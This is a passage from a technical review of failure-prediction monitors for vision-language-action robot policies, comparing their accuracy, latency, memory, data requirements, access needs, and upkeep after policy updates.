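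Temporal-difference learning raised the AUROC in all five tests on token probabilities but in only three of six on activations. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues used a simpler network that processes each step separately, temporal-difference learning lowered the AUROC in all six settings, by about 4 points on average. Part of the reason may be that they tuned the temporal-difference probes by Brier score and the SAFE probes by AUROC, which gives each an advantage on its own measure.

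The token results also bear on whether activations are necessary. When trained with temporal-difference learning, the recurrent network averaged 71.3 on token probabilities and 70.8 on activations across the five settings that had both. Gu and colleagues' much weaker token scores came from fixed formulas rather than a network trained on outcomes.

Training on outcomes matters because uncertainty about an action can be irrelevant to the task. If the people who recorded the demonstrations opened and closed an empty gripper at random, the policy will be uncertain about the gripper whenever it is empty, even though this doesn't affect success. A network trained on outcomes can learn to ignore that uncertainty, but average entropy includes all of it. Activations still did clearly better on the Franka arm, by 11 points.

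The predicted probabilities can also guide the policy's choice of actions. On three unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues sampled ten actions from OpenVLA at each step, simulated each one, and executed the one with the highest predicted chance of success. This raised the success rate by 13 percentage points, to 55 percent, while using a network trained on final outcomes gave 50 percent. The method needs an accurate simulator, so it cannot run directly on most real robots.

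The probabilities were unreliable on a different robot. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues applied the OpenVLA monitor trained on LIBERO-10 to the real WidowX arm, its AUROC was 53.7 percent and its Brier score was 0.413, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting a 50 percent chance of success.

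## What access, data and computing each method needs

Some monitoring methods need the policy's weights, some need the demonstrations it learned from, and some need recorded failures. Almost all the main methods also need successful rollouts to set a threshold. The table compares their requirements.

| Method | What it reads | Training demonstrations | Failed runs | Added time and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
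| SAFE | Activations | Not needed | For training | Under 1 ms (RTX 3090); 6 to 26 MB |
| VLA-TuG | Activations | Not needed | For training, with onset times; for calibration if it must certify early detection | 0.12 ms; 26.5 MB (RTX 4090) |
| Nearest neighbours | Activations | Not needed | As stored examples | 13.2 ms; 3.06 GB (RTX 4090) |
| Last-layer Mahalanobis distance | Activations | Needed | Not needed | One extra forward pass, or none |
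| VLAConf | Activations, robot state, step number | Needed | For calibration | 64.9 ms per query, policy included |
| Token probability | Token probabilities | Not needed | Only to convert scores to probabilities | 65.1 ms per query, policy included |
| Reworded prompts | Token probabilities for each rewording | Not needed | Only to convert scores to probabilities | 712.9 ms per query, policy included |
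| STAC | Repeated samples of planned actions | Not needed | Not needed | 21.3 ms for ten samples (RTX 4090) |
| Action chunk consistency | Planned actions | Not needed | Not needed | No extra policy computation |
| ActProbe | Planned actions, task description, elapsed time | Not needed | For training | 3 ms; about 24,000 parameters |
| Ensemble of policies | Actions or denoising directions of each policy | Needed to train the extra policies | Not needed | One more complete policy per member |

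### What the timings include

The times in the table are not directly comparable, because some include the policy's own computation and others don't. Podolinsky and colleagues timed VLA-TuG and the methods they compared it with on one RTX 4090 graphics card. They counted only the time to turn a new step's data into a score, which leaves out computing the activations, since the policy does that anyway. One call to GR00T takes 54 ms on that card, so VLA-TuG's 0.12 ms adds about 0.2 percent. The two SAFE probes took 0.03 and 0.07 ms.

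VLAConf's 64.9 ms, by contrast, includes a complete run of the policy. On the same hardware, Huang, Gu and colleagues measured 65.1 ms for token probability, which needs almost no computation beyond the policy's own. With π0.5, VLAConf took 164.7 ms and a simple cluster distance took 163.5 ms. VLAConf's scoring network therefore probably adds about a millisecond at most, so the 500-fold difference between the times for VLAConf and VLA-TuG in the table does not show how much slower VLAConf's scoring is. The method that uses reworded prompts took 11 times as long as token probability because the policy has to process each rewording.

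STAC's 21.3 ms includes drawing ten plans but not the ordinary policy call, so it lengthens each GR00T step by about 40 percent. On an older RTX 3090, Gu and colleagues found that drawing ten samples instead of one made π0 1.52 times slower and π0-FAST 2.21 times slower. Drawing ten samples takes much less time than making ten separate calls, presumably because the GPU processes them in parallel. But STAC was designed for larger batches and originally used 256 samples. Seligmann and colleagues had to test sampling methods on recorded rollouts because, with 32 samples, the methods were too slow to run live on the robot.

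Nearest-neighbour search keeps every training step, so its memory use and search time grow with the number of training rollouts. Each step's vector has 6,144 numbers, which take up about 25 kilobytes at four bytes per number, so 3.06 GB holds roughly 124,000 steps. A Mahalanobis distance on the same vectors needs only two matrices, one for successes and one for failures. They take up 302 MB however many rollouts there are, and scoring a step takes 0.41 ms.

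The last-layer version in VLA-FAIL needs activations computed from a fixed noise sample. The policy doesn't normally produce these, so the method needs one extra pass through the action expert, which can run while the policy is generating its actions. On an RTX 5090, adding all of VLA-FAIL raised the total time from 77 to 78 ms for π0.5 and from 136 to 139 ms for X-VLA. Memory use rose by less than half a percent. An operator can avoid the extra pass by always generating actions from the fixed noise sample, but the policy then loses its random variation and always picks the same one of two good grasps in the same situation.

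Huang and colleagues report that ActProbe's whole monitoring step takes 3 ms. Podolinsky and colleagues measured 0.15 ms for their own copy, so most of the 3 ms may come from the surrounding software or slower hardware. Neither figure includes the language model that encodes the task description. That model has 0.6 billion parameters, far more than the probe, but it runs only once per task.

### How much delay a robot can tolerate

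A monitor should finish before the policy's next call. In Podolinsky and colleagues' tests, the policy ran every 400 ms in simulation (LIBERO-X) and every 120 ms on the real robot. The learned probes are well within both limits without a graphics card. On four processor threads, VLA-TuG took 0.94 ms and SAFE-MLP took 0.03 ms. Nearest-neighbour search took 369 ms, which is most of the interval in simulation and about three times the interval on the real robot.

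Seligmann and colleagues point out that delay can itself cause failures. If the robot acts on old images, it can end up in states that its training data didn't cover. A slow monitor might therefore lower the success rate even if it never raised an alarm. But speed hardly matters when choosing among methods that take a few milliseconds or less, and the effort of collecting the data matters far more.

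### The cost of the data

For their real-robot experiments, Podolinsky and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T on 510 demonstrations of eight tasks. They then ran the policy 399 times to collect data for the monitors, and 254 of those attempts failed. The monitoring data required about four-fifths as many robot runs as the fine-tuning data.

Labeling with Gemini cost about one cent per failed rollout. In the LIBERO-X tests, VLA-TuG trained in 6.8 seconds, compared with 43.5 seconds for SAFE-LSTM and 114.5 seconds for SAFE-MLP. These times assume that the activations have already been saved.

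The Mahalanobis distance takes longer to prepare but needs much less robot time. Seligmann and colleagues spent 60 to 67 minutes passing one task's demonstrations through each fine-tuned policy and three minutes computing the means and covariances. Training a novelty network on the same features raised the total from about 70 minutes to 153 for RND and 183 for logpZO. The only new robot data was 20 successful rollouts for setting the threshold.

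This works only if the operator has the demonstrations, which is also true of VLAConf. A laboratory that fine-tunes its own policy has them, but someone who downloads another group's fine-tuned policy may not. For that user, a probe trained on new successes and failures may be the only practical way to use activations, even though failures are harder to collect.

### The cost of an ensemble

An ensemble of M separately trained policies needs M training runs, M sets of weights in memory and M policy calls for each decision. Fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained policy, as Römer, Seeliger and colleagues did, avoids repeating the pretraining, but each copy must still be fine-tuned, held in memory and called for each decision. Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned their policies on four A100 graphics cards, and each extra ensemble member would need another such run.

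π0.5 has 3.6 billion parameters. At two bytes each, one copy takes about 7.2 GB of memory, two take 14.4 GB and four take 28.8 GB.

Running time depends on whether the copies share a graphics card. If GR00T takes 54 ms per call, two copies running one after the other take 108 ms, just within the 120 ms available on the real robot. Four copies take 216 ms, so they would need more graphics cards or a robot that replanned less often. On LIBERO-X, where the policy has 400 ms, one card could run all four copies in time.

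### Who can use which method

In principle, anyone with a policy's weights can use every method in the table. Gu and colleagues downloaded a version of π0-FAST from openpi, Physical Intelligence's public code and model repository, and read the activations from its last layer while it controlled a Franka arm. Podolinsky and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T and did the same with its sixteenth layer. Both policies are open enough for activation probes, though a user may have to change the software that runs them so that it saves the activations.

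A team that has a policy's weights may not have its training data. Gu and colleagues collected no demonstrations for the Franka arm, because their π0-FAST had already been fine-tuned on DROID, a large robot dataset. SAFE needed only their new rollouts, but they would have had to process data from DROID to use the Mahalanobis distance or VLAConf.

The developer of a closed policy has the same access to activations as someone with open weights. It could run a probe on its own servers and send customers a failure score with each action chunk, without revealing the activations. Customers could set their own alarm thresholds from the scores of successful rollouts. Training the probe is harder because the developer needs to know which attempts failed, so customers would have to report outcomes or share video from their workplaces.

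Customers who receive only actions can use ActProbe or action chunk consistency. Both work best when the service returns the whole chunk, including actions the robot will not execute. Without those extra actions, customers can't compute action chunk consistency, and ActProbe can only measure jerkiness, as it does with OpenVLA.

A customer could also use STAC if the service returns a new random sample each time it receives the same images. But getting ten samples would probably take ten requests, which would lose the computation saved by processing them together. Token-probability methods need a policy that outputs actions as tokens and a service that returns the token probabilities. A customer could also monitor the camera images with a separate model, as FIDeL does, without any access to the policy.

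Huang and colleagues propose ActProbe for closed models, but they tested it on OpenVLA, π0, π0.5 and GR00T, which all have public weights. Their experiments don't show how it would perform with a robotics company's hosted policy. For example, a service that smoothed its actions before sending them could hide the inconsistencies that ActProbe detects. The other monitors in the table were also tested on open policies.

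### After a policy update

Further training can change a policy's activations even when its behaviour stays much the same. A probe learns which combinations of activation values go with failure, and an update can change which combinations those are. The activation vectors keep the same length, so the old probe still produces scores, with no warning that they may be wrong.

Each method needs different work after an update:

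- For SAFE and VLA-TuG, the operator should collect labeled rollouts with the new policy, retrain the probe and set a new threshold.
- For the Mahalanobis distance, the operator passes the demonstrations through the new policy again, recomputes the statistics and sets a new threshold.
- For VLAConf, the operator retrains the scoring network on the new activations and repeats the calibration with new successes and failures.
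- For an ensemble, the operator has to update every member.

Old recordings can save some of this work. If the operator kept the camera images and instructions, the new policy can be run on them to get activations for training a probe. However, the labels still describe what the old policy did. If the old policy dropped a pot that the new one would have held, the probe will learn to expect a failure that is no longer likely.

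Training VLA-TuG takes seven seconds, but collecting new failures for it may take hours of robot time, so retraining it whenever the policy changes may be less practical than Podolinsky and colleagues argue. Each LIBERO-X run used about 100 failures for calibration. If an updated policy fails 10 percent of the time, collecting that many would take about 1,000 attempts. At 30 seconds each, the robot would have to run continuously for more than eight hours.

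Methods that use only actions may also need retuning after a policy update, because the update can change how smoothly or quickly the robot moves. Seligmann and colleagues, for example, had to use much smaller bins for action-chunk entropy with X-VLA than with π0.5. They could keep the same settings for action-chunk consistency, but still set its threshold separately for each policy.

None of the studies that introduced the monitors in the table measures how much accuracy a probe loses when the policy is updated. The closest evidence comes from monitors that don't use activations. Karli and colleagues' token-based monitor still worked fairly well on a differently fine-tuned π0-FAST, and ActProbe kept some of its accuracy when moved from GR00T to π0.5. Both changes were larger than a routine update, but an activation probe could still lose more accuracy from a smaller one because it depends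 directly on the policy's internal features.

A direct test would run the old and new versions of a policy on the same tasks and score the new rollouts in three ways: with the old probe and threshold, with the old probe and a new threshold, and with a retrained probe. If a new threshold restored most of the accuracy, an operator could reset it after each update using a few dozen successful rollouts, without collecting new failures.
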